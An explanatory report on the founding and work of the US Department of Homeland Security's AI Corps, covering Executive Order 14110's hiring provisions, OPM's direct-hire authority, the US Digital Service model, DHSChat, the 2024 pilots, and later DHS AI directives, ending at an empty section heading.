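# The DHS AI Corps: its founding in February 2024 and its basis in Executive Order 14110

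## What DHS announced in February 2024

The DHS AI Corps was a team of artificial intelligence specialists that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up in 2024 inside the office of its chief information officer. DHS announced the team on 6 February 2024 at a recruiting event in Mountain View, California, and aimed to hire 50 people that year. About three months earlier, President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, which called for a government-wide push to hire AI talent, and DHS relied on quicker hiring procedures that followed from the order. Fifty people is not many for a department of 260,000, but in *Michael Boyce Advocates for Returning to DHS*, the team's first director, Michael Boyce, called it the largest civilian AI team in the federal government. He was then in his third week on the job and had only just met the first people to accept positions.

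### The department and its uses of AI

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government combined 22 agencies into DHS to keep foreign terrorists out. The department's work has since broadened considerably. In an April 2023 speech, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Tackling an Evolving Threat Landscape* (2023), Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas listed six missions: counterterrorism, border security, immigration, the protection of computer networks and critical infrastructure, disaster response and, newly added, crimes of exploitation such as human trafficking. The agencies that carry out this work are called components. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) inspects people and goods entering the country. The Transportation Security Administration screens air passengers, U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services decides applications for immigration benefits, and the Federal Emergency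 Management Agency (FEMA) prepares for disasters and helps survivors. The Coast Guard and the Secret Service are also components.

AI appeals to DHS largely because of the volume of work the department handles. Eric Hysen, its chief information officer, described one example to a House subcommittee in *How are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?* (2023), his testimony that September. More than 40,000 passenger vehicles a day pass through the San Ysidro port of entry in San Diego. Unlike airline passengers, the drivers generally send no information ahead, and the CBP officer at the first booth has less than a minute to assess each car. CBP therefore runs machine learning models over the crossing histories of vehicles. In the case Hysen described, a model took less than 1.4 seconds to flag a suspicious pattern in one car's history. The officer considered the alert and decided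 to send the car to secondary inspection, where colleagues found over 75 kilograms of narcotics in the rear quarter panels and the gas tank.

Hysen credited referrals from these models with 240 seizures so far in 2023. He did not say how many alerts turned up nothing, or how many of the 240 cars an officer would have stopped anyway, so the number is evidence that the models catch smugglers but doesn't measure how well. DHS officials gave reporters the same number five months later, at the launch of the AI Corps, according to the Reuters report *US agency to hire 50 AI experts to crack down on drugs* (Alper, 2024).

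After a hurricane, FEMA needs to know which buildings are damaged, and for years people had to look at aerial photographs to find out. FEMA's newer method combines machine learning with aerial and satellite imagery and data on wind speeds, building characteristics and the storm's path. The agency applied it to over one million structures after Hurricane Ian, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. In a later podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building Government's Largest Civilian AI Team*, Boyce said the number of images a person had to check had fallen from more than a million to roughly 70,000, though he noted that he was speaking from memory.

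DHS was already using AI before it founded the AI Corps. By September 2023, it had published 41 uses in its public inventory.

### The AI Task Force of April 2023

DHS had also tried to coordinate its AI work before. Mayorkas ordered an Artificial Intelligence Task Force in a memo of 20 April 2023 and announced it in a speech the next day. He put it under Hysen and Dimitri Kusnezov, the under secretary for science and technology.

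FEDagent's *DHS Launches Artificial Intelligence Task Force, New Efforts on China Security* sets out the four assignments in the memo:

- On trade, the task force was to use AI to screen cargo and identify goods that forced labor had produced.
- On drugs, it was to look for better ways to detect fentanyl shipments, intercept the chemicals that go into the drug and pick out targets in the criminal networks behind it.
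- On child sexual abuse online, it was to build AI into the forensic tools that investigators use to find victims and perpetrators.
- On critical infrastructure, it was to work with industry and academia to assess how AI would affect the department's ability to protect such systems.

All of these are orders to put AI to use except the last, which is a study. Mayorkas wanted a plan with milestones within 45 days and a progress report every 60 days after that. He set up the task force for one year, with a possible extension.

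In a letter from the House Oversight Committee (2023), Representative Nancy Mace, who chaired its subcommittee on information technology, applauded the memo's goal but complained that it contained neither the term "border security" nor "illegal immigration". The memo's four assignments did cover border matters such as fentanyl and cargo, but they did not mention people crossing the southern border, which was Mace's concern. She also worried that another task force would further fragment the government's AI policy, and she asked for a staff briefing within ten days.

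Boyce described the task force as a governing body that would work out the department's strategy on AI policy and some first steps for implementing it. It invited the components to propose pilot projects in generative AI (systems that produce text or images on request) and used headquarters funds to speed up the ones it chose. DHS's budget for fiscal year 2025 included a $5 million item for AI adoption and the task force's charter, according to *DHS AI Task Force (AITF)*, a profile by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that follows AI regulation. But the task force's two chairs each also had a large office to run, and a body of this kind can choose projects and follow up on reports but needs other people to write the software.

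In September 2023 Mayorkas gave Hysen the additional title of chief AI officer, the department's first (DHS 2023). A chief AI officer coordinates an agency's use of AI and manages its risks. He had worked in Silicon Valley as a software engineer and project manager before he helped found the US Digital Service, the White House unit that sends technologists into agencies. DHS modeled its Corps on that unit. In June 2024 Hysen told Congress that once he had the new job, part of his attention "quickly turned to attracting new talent" (*Finding 500,000*, 2024).

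### The announcement in Mountain View

Mayorkas and Hysen launched the recruiting drive on 6 February 2024 in Mountain View, in the middle of Silicon Valley. DHS chose the location to attract people who had never considered working for it. Nextgov's *DHS launches hiring push for new AI Corps* (2024) reported that applicants needed no government experience and could send an ordinary résumé instead of one in the government's format.

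Mayorkas publicly backed the project as secretary, while Hysen would run the hiring and house the team. According to Axios' *Homeland Security seeks AI talent from Silicon Valley* (2024), Mayorkas told a small crowd that DHS wanted to lead the federal government in using AI and had to earn the public's trust on privacy and civil liberties while doing so. He also admitted to "an underlying impatience" to show that government could do whatever the private sector can. Hysen acknowledged the bureaucracy, saying he had seen more paper in his first few weeks in government than in his whole career before. On the same day in Washington, the House of Representatives failed to impeach Mayorkas over his handling of the border, by 214 votes to 216, as Axios' *Mayorkas impeachment fails in stunning loss for House Republicans* (2024) reported. A week later, the House impeached him by 214 votes to 213 (Mascaro,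 2024).

Most accounts of the day, including Nextgov's and Reuters', give DHS's hiring goal as 50 people. Axios wrote "at least 50", which would make the number a minimum rather than a target and change how the result should be judged. The better evidence is for a target of 50. On the day of the announcement, the law firm Akin Gump's *DHS Launches Initiative to Hire 50 Artificial Intelligence Experts in 2024* (2024) described a "hiring sprint" to recruit 50 experts that year. In March, the government's own *Hiring Tech Talent to Promote Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (Performance.gov Team, 2024) used nearly the same words. In June, Hysen told Congress of a sprint to bring the Corps "to 50 personnel". Boyce said in The Cognitive Revolution that he had been "given these 50 positions", which sounds like a fixed number of jobs rather than a minimum he could exceed.

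To "recruit" 50 people in 2024 could still mean either that 50 people had accepted offers by the end of December or that 50 had started work by then, and in the federal government months can pass between the two.

The hiring pace was ambitious for DHS. The department had opened another special hiring program, the DHS Cybersecurity Service, in November 2021. By May 2024 that program had drawn nearly 25,000 applications and put 189 people to work, or about six a month. Their jobs ranged from entry level to executive. Hysen acknowledged to Congress that the program had taken too long to start and had missed its early hiring targets. The Corps would need to hire between four and five people a month from the start. Federal News Network reported from an event two days after the launch that Hysen wanted "pretty senior level talent".

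The new hires would belong to the Office of the Chief Information Officer at headquarters. Hysen said that his office would then "farm them out across the department as needed". Boyce later described the office as having roughly 700 federal employees, so a full Corps would make up about one in fourteen of them. Only three people in the office held political appointments. Hysen, the chief information officer who had set up the Corps, was one of them, so unlike its members he could not expect to stay through a change of president.

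DHS sought a wide range of skills. Akin Gump's summary lists AI, data science, data engineering, software engineering and cybersecurity, and Nextgov adds product development. These skills suit a team that builds and runs software, with machine learning researchers as only one part of it. DHS was much vaguer about what the team would build. Its news release, quoted in Alder's *DHS seeks 50 artificial intelligence experts for new AI Corps* on the news site FedScoop, named broad areas of work, from fentanyl to airport security. But Alper noted that the department gave no specifics about what the experts would do.

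### What DHS said it lacked

Mayorkas said in the release that government "needs the support and expertise of our country's foremost AI experts" to use the technology responsibly and to guard against people who would misuse it. In June he told Axios that DHS needed "that expertise" to lead the government in the safe use of AI (*DHS hires first 10 AI Corps members*, 2024). In a statement that Rascon quoted for the trade publication MeriTalk, Hysen said that more Americans deal with DHS each day than with any other federal agency, so the faster the department could put responsible AI to work, the more people would benefit.

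These reasons explain why DHS wanted AI experts better than they show how many it lacked. Hysen's June testimony mostly concerned cybersecurity, where he reported over 8,000 professionals in post and nearly 2,000 vacancies. For AI, he told the committee only that the need was "evident". He did not say how many AI specialists DHS already had or name any project that had stalled for lack of them. DHS clearly had some capable people, since its components had built the CBP and FEMA systems, but it may still have had far too few. It gave no public calculation to show why the figure was 50 rather than 20 or 200.

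Hysen's office already relied heavily on contractors, who by Boyce's rough figures made up about 2,300 of its roughly 3,000 workers. Boyce came closest to explaining why DHS wanted employees instead when he argued for a central team that built some products of its own. He said such a team could try risky ideas that a busy operational office had no time for, and that people who had never delivered an AI system were in a poor position to tell the components how to do it. This is a sensible argument for having skilled people at headquarters, but it is not really an argument against contractors, and Boyce did not offer it as one. In the same interview, he encouraged small companies to bid for DHS work and offered to help them find their way in.

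## How Executive Order 14110 made the hiring possible

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring rules, 60 days to consider whether agencies needed a faster way to hire AI specialists. On 29 December 2023, OPM issued the rules that DHS relied on when it opened its recruiting drive less than six weeks later, in February 2024. The order made it easier for DHS to fill the AI Corps but did not require DHS to create it.

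### What section 10.2 asked for

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), as it is titled in the Federal Register, is 36 pages long and covers subjects as different as synthetic DNA and housing discrimination. Section 10.2, on staffing, called for a "national surge in AI talent" inside the federal government, which officials came to call the AI talent surge.

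The order gave the directors of two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), 45 days to decide which areas of government most needed AI specialists, which skills to look for first and which hiring routes were quickest. They chose the government's own use of AI, the regulation of AI, and research, according to *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. The AI Corps would belong to the first of these areas.

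Within the same 45 days, the president's deputy chief of staff for policy had to convene an AI and Technology Talent Task Force. Its members included the director of OPM and officials who dealt with personnel, data and technology. The task force was to speed up AI hiring across the government, track it and report to the president within 180 days. Three existing programs, the US Digital Service, the Presidential Innovation Fellows and the US Digital Corps, also had 45 days to draw up recruiting plans and start carrying them out, along with OPM and the agencies' own talent programs. The Innovation Fellows spend a year as senior advisers in agencies, and the Digital Corps is a two-year fellowship for people early in their careers.

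OPM got the longest list of tasks.

| Deadline | What OPM had to do |
|---|---|
| 60 days (29 December 2023) | Review the need for flexible hiring, and grant direct-hire authority for AI jobs where it found this appropriate |
| 60 days (29 December 2023) | Consider allowing temporary appointments, outside the competitive system, for staff to carry out the order |
| 90 days (28 January 2024) | Coordinate a pooled hiring action, in which several agencies recruit from one set of applicants |
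| 120 days (27 February 2024) | Issue guidance on the use of existing pay incentives |
| 180 days (27 April 2024) | Issue policy on hiring for skills, set up a working group of personnel staff and technical recruiters, and review what the government expects of its senior executives and civil engineers |
| 365 days (29 October 2024) | Bring in new qualifications for senior executives, as appropriate |

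The order also required OPM to help find ways to speed up the vetting of new employees, but it set no deadline for this. That was a gap for a security department, because selecting candidates faster does not shorten their background checks.

One paragraph of section 10.2 required every agency, including DHS, to use "all appropriate hiring authorities" to hire AI talent quickly and to allow for such staff in its workforce plans and budgets. It did not set a number of hires or a deadline.

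### What OPM changed

In ordinary competitive hiring, an agency announces a job and its personnel staff check which applicants meet the minimum qualifications. They then rate and rank those applicants, give veterans the preference the law allows, and send the manager a short list of candidates. A later OPM post, *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, put the average time to make a federal hire at 87 days.

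Direct-hire authority lets an agency skip the steps of rating and ranking candidates, so a manager who finds a qualified person can make an offer without waiting for a ranked list. The agency can also set aside veterans' preference, as Government Executive's *OPM authorizes hiring flexibilities for AI* (2024) explained. This makes hiring faster but harms some applicants, mainly veterans, who lose the advantage that preference gave them.

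OPM's December 2023 memo granted every agency direct-hire authority for four occupations: IT specialists, computer scientists working on AI, computer engineers working on AI, and management and program analysts. Alder's *OPM authorizes direct hire authority, excepted service appointments* notes that OPM had already opened direct hire to data scientists and operations researchers that September. Because this was before Biden signed the order, DHS could have hired data scientists this way without it. Only the authority for the other four occupations came from the order.

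The authority runs until the end of 2028 unless OPM withdraws it sooner. Accounts differ on the highest grade the memo covers. Government Executive gave GS-13, but GAO, the better source because it examined the memo as part of its audit, gave GS-15. Nextgov reported that DHS was hiring for the Corps at GS-15, the top grade of the government's general pay scale, so DHS could not have used the authority for the Corps if the limit had been GS-13.

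The same memo allowed temporary appointments under Schedule A, a category of jobs that agencies may fill outside the competitive system. OPM restricted these appointments to support work, such as studying an agency's workforce or onboarding technical staff, and excluded technical AI jobs. So DHS might have used Schedule A to hire someone to help recruit the Corps, but not to hire its engineers. Government Executive reported that the memo limited appointments to two years. The White House task force later wrote "up to four years" in its report, but the memo's figure is more reliable.

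GAO dates OPM's memo to Friday, 29 December 2023, the sixtieth day after the order and the last day before OPM would have missed its deadline. Press reports can leave the impression that OPM acted in January 2024, but they fit GAO's date. Fortune (2024) wrote on 4 January that the office had acted "in recent days", Government Executive, also in January, placed the memo late in the previous week, and Alder called it a Friday memo.

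OPM's other early tasks mattered less to DHS. For the pooled hiring action, ten experts from nine agencies identified the skills a government data scientist needs, and OPM advertised the job in January 2024. The guidance on pay came out on 27 February, three weeks after DHS started recruiting, and covered existing incentives such as recruitment bonuses and help with student loans. With direct hire, the government could make offers sooner, but it still could not match what technology companies paid.

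### What the order required of DHS

The order never mentions an AI Corps, and no part of it requires DHS to form a team of AI specialists, although DHS announced the Corps about three months later and told reporters, including Alder, that it was using OPM's new authorities. The omission is unlikely to be an oversight, because Biden explicitly required new bodies elsewhere in the order. He directed the Department of Health and Human Services to establish an AI task force and the Department of Energy to establish an office to coordinate its AI work.

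The order did give DHS a great deal else to do. Hendrix (2023), in *White House Executive Order on AI Gives Sweeping Mandate to DHS*, noted that it involved nearly every federal agency, but he put DHS in the headline. Its main duties were these:

- On critical infrastructure, the agencies responsible for each sector had to send DHS an assessment of the risks from AI within 90 days and every year after that. DHS then had until day 180 to work the government's existing AI risk framework into safety guidelines for the owners and operators.
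- On weapons, DHS had 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had to report to the president and recommend ways to regulate the models that posed such a risk. It also had to develop tests of the screening that suppliers of synthetic DNA carry out on orders.
- On computer security, DHS had 180 days to complete a pilot project that used AI to find and fix flaws in important government software, apart from national security systems.
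- On immigration, DHS and the State Department had 90 days to take steps to speed up visas for people coming to work on or study AI. DHS also had to review the longer-term routes open to such people.
- On intellectual property, DHS had 180 days to develop a program against the theft of AI-related inventions and data.

The last of these came closest to an order to hire, because the program had to include staff "dedicated to" collecting and analyzing reports of theft. But those staff would investigate crimes through the National Intellectual Property Rights Coordination Center rather than build software for the chief information officer.

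The order also required DHS to establish an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, which readers can easily confuse with the Corps. The board was a committee of experts from companies, universities and government, set up to advise the secretary and the people who run critical infrastructure on making the use of AI in that infrastructure more secure. The Corps was DHS's own idea and consisted of full-time employees who would work on the department's own AI projects.

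The order's staffing provisions required DHS to use faster hiring routes where appropriate, plan for AI specialists and train its existing employees. DHS itself decided to put new specialists in one central team of fifty, modeled on the US Digital Service. It may have been moving toward such a team before the order, since Hysen had become chief AI officer the previous month and soon turned to recruiting.

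The White House nonetheless counted the Corps as part of the surge. Its recruiting page, *Join the National AI*, listed the team among the places to apply. In April 2024, the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024) called the launch of the Corps "one of the most successful uses" of direct-hire authority. That was generous, since DHS did not announce its first ten hires until two months later.

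### The surge in numbers

The task force sent that report to the president on 26 April, a day before it was due. By its count, agencies had hired more than 150 people into "AI and AI-enabling" roles between the signing of the order and the end of March. The Presidential Innovation Fellows had added 21 and the US Digital Service one. The three technology programs planned to hire 72 more by the end of August, and agencies planned to hire over 500 more by the end of September 2025. Federal News Network's *White House looks to add 500 AI experts to federal workforce* (2024) refers to this last goal in its headline. The fifty people DHS wanted would be about a tenth of that goal. The 500 excludes the Department of Defense, which planned to hire over 9,000 by the same date.

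The agencies reported these hiring numbers themselves, and "AI-enabling" is a broad term that covers lawyers, program managers and recruiters as well as engineers. The task force also wrote that the technology programs were on track to bring in 94 people by the summer. That total included the 22 people the programs had already hired and the 72 still to come, but GAO mistakenly described all 94 as additional.

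A shortage of applicants does not seem to have been the main difficulty. In the month after the order, applications for AI jobs at the technology programs were an average of 288% higher than in earlier periods. The US Digital Service had the largest increase, more than twentyfold, but had made only one AI hire by the end of March. Direct hire was not yet routine, with about 30% of the government's announcements for AI and AI-enabling jobs using it.

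Olivia Zhu, a White House official, later put the total at over 200, according to GovCIO's *Federal AI Chiefs Laud Hiring Authorities in Search for AI Talent*. In a November fact sheet, OPM (2024) put it at over 250 "AI practitioners" in the past year. If that term covers the same jobs as the April count, the government had added only about 80 people in more than seven months and would have had to hire much faster to reach 500 more by the following September.

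GAO's audit, published in September 2024, was more favorable. GAO checked 13 of the order's requirements on AI management and staffing and found that agencies had fully implemented all of them. Four of the 13 were OPM's, including the review that led to direct-hire authority, but none of the 13 required an agency to hire anyone. The order contained more than 100 requirements, and GAO had picked ones that were due by the end of March 2024, affected the whole government and had clear deliverables. Some were also easy to meet. For example, the order asked the board of a federal technology fund to "consider" giving priority to AI projects, and GAO rated this fully implemented because officials said the board had discussed the idea at two meetings.

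Some work that GAO counted as "fully implemented" was finished late. The General Services Administration was due to issue a framework for approving AI cloud services in January 2024 but issued it on 27 June. GAO reasonably counted this as done. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) is harder to defend, because it said in October 2024 that agencies had completed all of the year's actions on schedule.

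### The warning of a "talent blip"

In February 2024, Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, warned in Nextgov/FCW's *OPM pushes ahead on AI workforce policy, but key deliverables are overdue* (2024) that the surge could become a "talent blip". He praised OPM for authorizing direct hire but criticized it for missing a July 2022 deadline under an older law, the AI in Government Act of 2020. That law required OPM to estimate how many AI employees each agency had, forecast how many it would have in two and five years, and either create an official job category for AI or update an existing one.

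OPM replied that it had finished the estimates and forecasts, although GAO had reported in December 2023 that OPM could not document them. OPM rejected a single job category because agencies do AI work in many occupations, nearly 30 by its later count. It said it would instead publish a guide to help agencies classify these jobs. OPM's point about occupations is reasonable, but without a common category it is hard to count the government's AI specialists, and the surge's own counts had this problem.

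Ho (2024) repeated the warning in the *Washington Post* in March, adding that fewer than 1% of people with PhDs in AI go into public service. OPM's November fact sheet only partly addresses this concern. It lists an October job fair with over 2,000 people registered and some 3,400 on the waiting list, and training sessions for nearly 18,000 federal employees. These figures show plenty of interest in government work, but not how many of the new specialists would stay.

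Many of them left in 2025. Alms (2025), citing TIME, reported that AI experts from the surge were among the hundreds of thousands of employees who departed as the Trump administration cut the federal workforce. Ho's word fits what happened, but his explanation fits less well because better forecasts and a new job category would have done little to protect recent hires from cuts on that scale.

### The revocation of January 2025

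President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The law firm Linklaters, in *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, took this as a sign that he wanted lighter regulation of AI, since Biden's order had imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers.

The revocation ended the presidential instructions for DHS to collect yearly assessments of infrastructure risks and maintain the Safety and Security Board, and for agencies to hire AI talent rapidly. But revoking an order does not automatically undo what agencies have done under their own powers. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*, the new administration kept much of the structure built under Biden, including chief AI officers and public inventories of AI uses.

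The direct-hire authority also appears to have survived. It rested on OPM's memo, which would remain in force through 2028 unless OPM ended it. *Human Resources Flexibilities for Recruiting and Retaining Information Technology*, an undated memo that OPM keeps among its recent guidance, still says that agencies have government-wide direct-hire authority for certain AI jobs. The Schedule A appointments had a weaker basis, because OPM had allowed them so that agencies could carry out Biden's order, which was revoked on 20 January.

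The revocation did not abolish the AI Corps, because the order had not created it. The secretary of homeland security could still keep the team or close it, and the revocation did not dismiss anyone who had joined. But the Corps lost the support of a White House that had told agencies to hire people like its members and had cited the team as a success.

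## The US Digital Service model and the stated mission

DHS modeled the AI Corps on the US Digital Service (USDS), which sends small teams of technologists to work inside agencies. The main differences were that the Corps served a single department and that DHS advertised its jobs without a fixed term. The Corps' mission was to apply AI to the department's work while protecting privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.

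### How USDS worked

President Obama created USDS within OMB in August 2014, after the botched launch of HealthCare.gov, the federal website for buying health insurance. Four years later, USDS had about 180 designers, engineers, product managers and recruiters, according to a recruiting sheet from the U.S. Digital Service (2018).

These people came for six months to two years, on what USDS called tours of duty, which they could renew once. That fits the four-year limit in GovCIO Media & Research's *USDS Developing Innovative Approach to Private-Sector Hiring*. The short terms were a deliberate break from most federal agencies, which encourage long careers. By its own count, USDS brought more than 700 technologists into government in its first ten years, and over 100 of them stayed on in permanent agency jobs.

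USDS chose projects where it could do the most for the greatest number of people in the greatest need. It then assigned a small team with a mix of skills to work alongside an agency's staff and contractors. The team might help the agency buy new technology, repair an old system or hire its own specialists. Once the agency could manage without help, USDS called its people back to OMB and gave them another project. By the time of its *2024 Impact Report* (2024), USDS had worked with 31 agencies on projects including tax filing and the import of baby formula during a shortage.

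DHS knew the model well because USDS had helped it build a system that let immigrants apply for benefits and track their cases online. According to the 2018 recruiting sheet, DHS had processed every naturalization application electronically since October 2017. USDS also had a team inside the department.

### What DHS copied and what it changed

Boyce told The Cognitive Revolution that the Corps was partly Hysen's "brainchild" and that Hysen wanted to bring the USDS model to DHS. Boyce accepted his interviewer's description of the team as an internal consultancy. The Corps resembled USDS most in how the teams worked and least in the terms on which people joined.

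| | USDS | AI Corps |
|---|---|---|
| Where it sat | OMB, in the White House | The chief information officer's office at DHS |
| Whom it served | Agencies across the government | DHS's components and headquarters |
| Terms of employment | Six months to two years, renewable once | No fixed term in the job notice |
| How it worked | Small teams inside agencies | Small teams inside components, plus policy work and products of its own |
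| Who chose projects | USDS, by public need | DHS leaders, after the Corps and its partners had agreed on a plan |

Boyce planned to put about half of the Corps into teams of two to five people, each working with a component on one of its priorities. Roughly a fifth would deal with policy, governance and oversight. The rest would form an "incubator" that built and owned some AI products centrally.

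Project ideas came from senior executives and from employees who had been trying out ChatGPT. For a large project, Boyce made his staff write a one- or two-page plan before he would agree to a meeting. Once he and the office requesting the work approved the plan, they took it to the department's leaders and asked for people and money. Unlike USDS, which could move its staff elsewhere if a project went badly, the Corps had to keep working with the same components and answered to the same secretary as they did.

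Hysen (2024) told Congress that his lessons from USDS were outreach to technologists, flexible pay and hiring rules, faster onboarding and a culture of collaboration. DHS never said it had copied the tours of duty. DHS's *IT Specialist Artificial Intelligence*, the notice for the 50 jobs, included a possible one-year probationary period but set no end date. This gave the Corps a better chance than USDS of keeping people who had learned how DHS works. The jobs were also fully remote, as were only about 3% of openings on the government's job site, according to Federal Times' *Unicorn alert Homeland Security posts rare ad for all remote AI Corps* (2024).

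### The people who had served in both

Hysen had helped found USDS, and Boyce had been a product and strategy lead there, according to FedScoop's *DHS picks OMB official to lead its new AI Corps*. DHS (2024) announced in June that the first ten members of the Corps included Raquel Romano, who had been an engineering lead at USDS and a software engineer at Google. Another of the ten, Jenny Kim, joined from the consulting firm McKinsey & Company but had earlier worked for two related teams, the DHS Digital Service and the Defense Digital Service.

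Boyce started at DHS as a refugee officer, traveling abroad to interview refugees and decide whether they qualified for resettlement in the United States. He began writing code because he was most interested in problems with the process itself. After about two years at USDS, where one of his titles was "bureaucracy hacker", he became chief of innovation and design for the refugee and asylum directorate of U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS). In late 2022 DHS lent him to OMB, where he helped write the passage of Executive Order 14110 on the federal use of generative AI, which discouraged agencies from simply blocking such tools.

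He said openly that he was not "an AI guy" by the usual definition. He could write software and had overseen machine learning projects at USCIS, but he saw his job as guiding specialists through the department. He told new arrivals, who often wanted to prove their worth immediately, to listen first. His background was probably more useful than specialist AI expertise for leading a team that depended on the cooperation of 22 agencies and offices.

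### The two halves of the mission

At the launch, DHS named six areas for the first half of the mission, which Federal Times listed:

- countering fentanyl
- combating child sexual exploitation and abuse
- improving immigration services
- securing travel
- protecting critical infrastructure
- strengthening cybersecurity

When DHS announced the first ten hires in June, it named the same areas except travel and did not explain the omission. Both lists were closer to a summary of the department's work than to a plan for 50 people.

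DHS wrote in its recruiting text, which Seldon reproduced in *DHS AI Corps is Hiring 50 Artificial Intelligence IT Specialists*, that members would improve services and support the homeland security mission "while safeguarding privacy, civil rights, and civil liberties". The job notice included this among seven typical duties, as a duty to identify and reduce risks such as bias and the misuse of personal data. Most of the others concerned finding uses for AI, building products and winning the support of leaders.

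### DHSChat

The Corps' best-known product was DHSChat, an internal chatbot that DHS launched on 17 December 2024. Employees could already use commercial tools such as ChatGPT and Claude if they took training and got their supervisor's approval, but only with public information. That rule kept immigration files out of outside systems, but it also prevented employees from using generative AI for much of the department's everyday work.

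DHSChat accepted nonpublic information but not classified material. Boyce (2024) wrote in *DHS's Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools* that employees could use DHSChat to summarize long documents, generate computer code and speed up repetitive work such as data entry. DHS opened it to all of its roughly 19,000 headquarters employees and to selected users in ten operating agencies.

Shortly before the launch, Boyce said on a podcast that half of its listeners could probably build a basic version of the chatbot in 15 minutes. His team had spent most of its effort on keeping logs, connecting the tool to security monitoring systems, and running it on a cloud service that met federal security requirements. MeriTalk reported that DHS also assessed the effects on privacy, wrote rules of behavior and prepared training for users. Specialists in privacy, civil rights and civil liberties from across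 the department helped design the safeguards.

The Corps shares credit for DHSChat with others. Nextgov/FCW's *Homeland Security CTO announces departure* names David Larrimore, the department's chief technology officer, as the leader of its development. Boyce reported to Larrimore, so both accounts can be right, with the Corps doing much of the building on a project that Larrimore led.

Boyce had been proud that DHS let people use commercial generative AI tools, but the department later relied more on its own. Antoine McCord, a later chief information officer, told the components to start restricting access to commercial tools and directed staff to internal alternatives, according to CDO Magazine. The U.S. Coast Guard ordered its employees to stop using commercial tools for work immediately and to cancel any subscriptions.

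### The three pilots of 2024

DHS also tested generative AI in three components in 2024, in pilots that grew out of the AI Task Force's call for proposals. A year after Biden signed the order, DHS announced that all three had succeeded, according to FedScoop's *DHS touts AI work and pilots a year after executive order*. The Corps built one of the systems but had no known role in at least one other pilot.

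USCIS used a language model to play the applicant in training for officers who interview people seeking protection in the United States. Previously, experienced officers had been taken off their own cases to play this role. When asked why the applicant had fled, early versions of the model cited sections of immigration law, so the developers rewrote the instructions until it gave the short, incomplete answers that officers actually hear. Officers reviewed the training favorably, and USCIS said it would continue assessing it. Boyce said his team had only helped the system through the final stages and had not built it.

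Homeland Security Investigations, which pursues crimes such as human smuggling and child sexual abuse, wanted a better way to search its large collections of leads. A member of the Corps built a system that finds relevant records and passes them to Llama 3, a language model that Meta lets others download and run. He began with a search that matches records by meaning, then added a search for exact words because names and phone numbers often connect investigations. He then had the model judge how relevant each result was. Boyce said the employee had run many automated tests, but gave no scores. The agency's announced result was only a plan to "continue to test and optimize" such models.

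FEMA piloted a language model to help draft hazard mitigation plans, which set out how a community will reduce damage from future disasters. It concluded that it first needed to help users understand AI and to hear from the communities. No account of this pilot credits the Corps.

Calling the three tools "successful" as a group therefore somewhat overstates the results. Users liked the training tool, the search tool was still being tested, and FEMA had mainly learned from the planning tool what to do before trying again.

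### Whether the Corps could stop a harmful use

The Corps could set limits on the products it built and advise other offices about theirs. Its published duties gave it no power to halt a component's project, and a component planning something harmful could leave the Corps out. The job notice described "consultation and input" for government leaders, and Boyce said he was there to work with "the people who want to be partnered with".

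A January 2025 DHS directive made the chief AI officer responsible for leading AI governance and oversight, ExecutiveGov reported. The directive barred employees from relying on AI output as the sole basis for law enforcement actions or for denying benefits. It also prohibited improper profiling and unlawful or improper large-scale surveillance, according to FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance*. Until that month, Hysen was both chief AI officer and head of the office that housed the Corps, and Boyce met him weekly. A Corps member who saw a danger therefore had a short route to someone with authority, but the Corps could not make the decision itself.

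In 2023, before DHS founded the team, Hysen said the department's policies would keep its use of AI "free from discrimination" and fully lawful. In 2024 DHS promised to identify which of its AI uses could affect people's rights or safety and therefore needed closer scrutiny. CBP published several of its privacy reviews that August.

Critics have since questioned how DHS makes such judgments. In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026), an analyst at the legal group Democracy Forward, objected that the department avoids classifying tools as high-risk by saying that a person reviews their output. Froude called this defense a fallacy. Human review can catch errors, but the objection has force wherever the reviewer has little time or independent information. At the San Ysidro crossing, for example, an officer with less than a minute per car may find it hard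 to dismiss an alert. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argued that DHS and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal standards for disclosing their uses of AI.

### The directive of October 2026

In October 2026 DHS quietly released a revised directive, in effect since September, that lets the chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including the prohibitions. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that most of the text follows the 2025 version and that the ban on improper large-scale surveillance remains. But the chief privacy officer, who previously had to ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections, now has to ensure only that it complies with them.

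Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Wilkinson that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". He pointed out that the privacy and civil rights offices do not independently review waivers, that DHS need not disclose them to Congress or the public, and that they never expire. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, acknowledged that waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy but expected any capable official to find a justification.

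That legal limit matters because the chief AI officer cannot use a waiver to make unlawful surveillance lawful. The waiver power is most worrying where the department's rules are stricter than the law, because there a waiver removes the only protection. Bowman's complaint about secrecy is the strongest objection, since outsiders cannot challenge a waiver they don't know about.

In September 2026 ICE awarded a $125 million contract for services that would let it monitor a million people and try to identify criminal or fraudulent behavior before it happens. An ICE spokesperson told Wilkinson that the agency would check any use of AI under the contract against the directive.

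## Hiring against the goal, and what became of the team

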